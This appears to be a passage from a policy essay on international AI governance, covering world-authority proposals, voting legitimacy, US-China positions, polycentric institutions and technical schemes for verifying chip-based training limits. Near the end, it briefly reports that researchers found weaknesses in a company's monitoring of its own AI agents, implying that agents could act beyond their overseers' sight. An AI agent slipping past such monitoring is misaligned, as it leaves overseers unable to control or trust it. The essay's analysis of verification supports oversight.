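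Creating the authority might also be worse than living without it. Rousseau believed that only a revolution could unite Europe, and that it might do more harm at once than the union would prevent for ages. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö is willing to accept something close to such a revolution. Tanyi's introduction to a collection of essays on world government reports that Tännsjö used to favor a gradual move to global democracy but now thinks climate change leaves no time for it. He proposes that the UN Security Council stage a coup and rule as a global despot, with democracy to follow. The obvious objection is that the despot might have no reason to give up power, and this would be harder to answer if the despot also controlled the most advanced AI.

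Coeckelbergh replies that global governance does not have to mean a world government, and that a world government does not have to be undemocratic or built like a nation state. Koenig-Archibugi, a political scientist, argues that a single world government would not bring global tyranny and may be more plausible and desirable than most theorists think. Coeckelbergh's first point is a good defense of the modest proposals, because inspectors who count chips and have no army could leak secrets or write dishonest reports but could not rule anyone. The point is a weak defense of a joint project, which would have a monopoly on advanced AI and members willing to destroy its competitors.

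Defenders of an authority can also point out that a race might end in tyranny. A country that won a decisive and permanent advantage would, like the authority, have no rival, and nobody would have agreed to its rule. But an authority might last much longer than a race. Even a 0.1 per cent chance each year of becoming tyrannical would add up to nearly 10 per cent over a century. A treaty that expired unless its members renewed it would reduce this danger, but its members could prepare to resume the race on the expiry date.

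### Whose authority and whose values

In their 2022 work on AI governance, the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that an institution's legitimacy depends on how it makes decisions as well as on its results, and requires at least a minimum of democracy. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Tallberg, Erman and colleagues likewise ask both whether global rules on AI come from a fair process and whether they distribute benefits and burdens fairly.

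Any voting rule for a global authority would cause problems. If each UN member had one vote, China and India would together have 2 votes out of 193, although they have about 35 per cent of the world's people. Allocating votes by population would be more democratic, but the United States would then have about 4 per cent of the votes despite having most of the computing power. It would have the most to regulate and therefore a strong reason to stay out.

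Coeckelbergh answers that political thinkers have always had to reconcile authority with legitimacy, and that supporters of global governance already want ordinary people and poorer countries to take part. He concedes that the UN's earlier advisory body on AI had a rather selective membership. He also dislikes how much influence the fear of superintelligence has given people like Altman, who "create the problem but also claim to sell the solution". Altman told the Security Council in 2026 that "labs in San Francisco alone" must not make the most important decisions.

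Erman's work on global democracy makes the problem worse for a Hobbesian. According to Tanyi, Erman separates the functions of a state and asks what democracy requires of each. She concludes that global democracy needs a world parliament and perhaps world courts, but not necessarily a world executive. The race-to-the-bottom argument leads to the opposite priority, since the authority it proposes would exist mainly to enforce. If the world had an enforcer before it had a legislature, the enforcer would answer to whichever governments set it up.

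Countries may also disagree about what AI rules should protect. In 2024 Coeckelbergh was not very worried about this, arguing that human rights institutions had achieved some success despite decades of similar criticism and that ethical guidelines for AI looked "surprisingly similar" around the world. All 193 countries then in UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, adopted one set of guidelines in 2021, but according to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States did not adopt it after rejoining in 2023.

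By 2025 he was less confident. He cites the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong's criticism that a framework of individual rights may not suit cultures that give more weight to the community, and notes that countries outside the West might see global rules as a new form of colonialism and block them. He now prefers to look for common ground through dialogue and let each culture interpret shared principles in its own way.

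Flexible interpretation works better for privacy rules than for a limit on dangerous training, which is useless unless everyone interprets it the same way. But such a limit requires much less agreement about values, because a government can fear an engineered epidemic without sharing another's view of privacy. Before the summit in September 2026, Xi said China and the United States both had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to discuss keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two countries disagree more about how great the danger is and who would gain from slowing down.

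### Refusal and capture

At the Security Council meeting, the US representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body and said international cooperation should focus on sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation and cooperation across borders. His request does not mean China would accept foreign inspectors, and a country that is behind in AI has less to lose by calling for restraint.

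Coeckelbergh answers this kind of objection by citing aviation and nuclear technology, where states have accepted international rules. Those regimes show that states will join bodies that set standards, but none of these bodies can overrule a great power.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the same meeting that the race results from the companies' choices and "is not a law of nature". Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he urged governments to create binding international rules. He is right that the companies have a choice, but in an assurance game, telling each one to choose better may accomplish little. Binding rules would address this problem if governments could trust one another to follow them.

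A great power that does join may want to take control. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organization in Shanghai as part of a push to shape AI governance outside the UN system. The organization need not become a rival to the UN, since its founding agreement endorses the UN Charter and Guterres attended the signing. But China proposed the organization, recruited its first members and hosts it, so China is likely to have great influence over it. The United States would have similar influence over any body that relied on American chips and technical experts. An authority that neither country could control would probably have to give each of them a veto, and then it could not restrain either one against its will.

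### Many bodies instead of one

In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international institutions to ask whether one body should govern AI. They found that a central institution has more political weight, wastes less effort and can stop governments from picking whichever forum suits them. But it may also be slow to act and unable to adapt when the technology changes, and it must choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many do. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be useful, but that being stuck with a bad one might be worse than having none.

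A treaty limit on the computing power used for training, for example, could prove brittle. Developers might find that they can match a larger model's abilities by letting a smaller one think for longer. The limit would then fail to cover some dangerous models, and changing it might take years if every member had to ratify the change.

The main alternative is polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies make rules and none has the final say. The Carnegie Endowment's regime complex is one form of it. These bodies can work on different problems at the same time, choose members to suit each task, and start with informal promises instead of waiting for a treaty. The United States and China can discuss dangerous incidents without settling anything else, and specialists expect little more of them. Kyle Chan suggested to VOA that the two countries would focus on incidents such as an accidental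 AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Overlap between institutions also protects against failure. If three bodies each had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous project, the chance that at least one noticed it would be 88 per cent. That advantage mostly disappears if all three depend on the same company's reports. The Carnegie Endowment warns that overlapping institutions can leave gaps and rivals can set up competing bodies to weaken the ones they dislike.

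The greater difficulty is a state that stays outside. For many problems, partial membership brings partial benefits. If 180 countries banned biased hiring software, their workers would be better off whatever the other countries did. But a superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger every country, so a single outsider able to build one could undo the others' work. Members could deny the outsider chips, trade and investment, but this works only against a country that depends on them. A polycentric system can therefore do a good deal about ordinary harms without the United States and China, but it can do very little about uncontrollable superintelligence unless those two countries have an agreement that each can verify the other is keeping.

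### Checking chips without a sovereign

Each clean inspection gives a state more reason to trust its rival. In the assurance game described earlier, a state prefers safety if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be safe. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is safe, and inspectors would catch half of all violations and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57 per cent, and the state switches from racing to restraint. A clean inspection would be enough to cause this switch as long as inspectors caught more than a third of violations. If the state began with only 10 per cent confidence, they would have to catch about 89 per cent. Frequent inspections also help in a prisoner's dilemma, because cheating is less tempting when the other side will soon notice.

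Specialized chips are the most promising thing to monitor, because training the largest models takes many thousands of them. Governments could begin by registering chips when they leave the factory and then checking where they are. A server at a known location can send a chip a signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location partly in this way.

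Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a private record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the fingerprints matched. They would need to examine only a random sample of the chips. If 2 per cent of the chips in a data center were working on a forbidden model, a sample of 149 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, whether the data center held 100,000 chips or a million.

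Two governments could enforce an agreement to limit AI development without a sovereign above them. Each could send its own inspectors to the other, or both could use a neutral agency. If one side cheated, the other would stop limiting its own development as a penalty.

Much of the technology for verifying an agreement is still unproven. In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely separate ways to verify one, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. They found the combination promising but wrote that many of the tools did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. The United States and China have not announced a trial of any such system in each other's data centers.

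Millions of chips already in use lack the necessary features, so inspectors would have to attach equipment to them or rely on other evidence. Random sampling works only in buildings that inspectors know about. The software that reports what a chip is doing would have to withstand a government's best hackers, and perhaps AI agents. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that even a company monitoring its own agents can miss a great deal.

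Both countries would also have to trust the equipment. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. A device that can prove to American officials what a Chinese data center is doing might also be used to steal information from it or switch it off, and American officials would have the same suspicion of a Chinese device. The two governments might have to design the equipment together, with each free to take samples apart. Until such a device is built and both sides have tried to break it, nobody can say whether inspectors would catch a third of violations or nine tenths.
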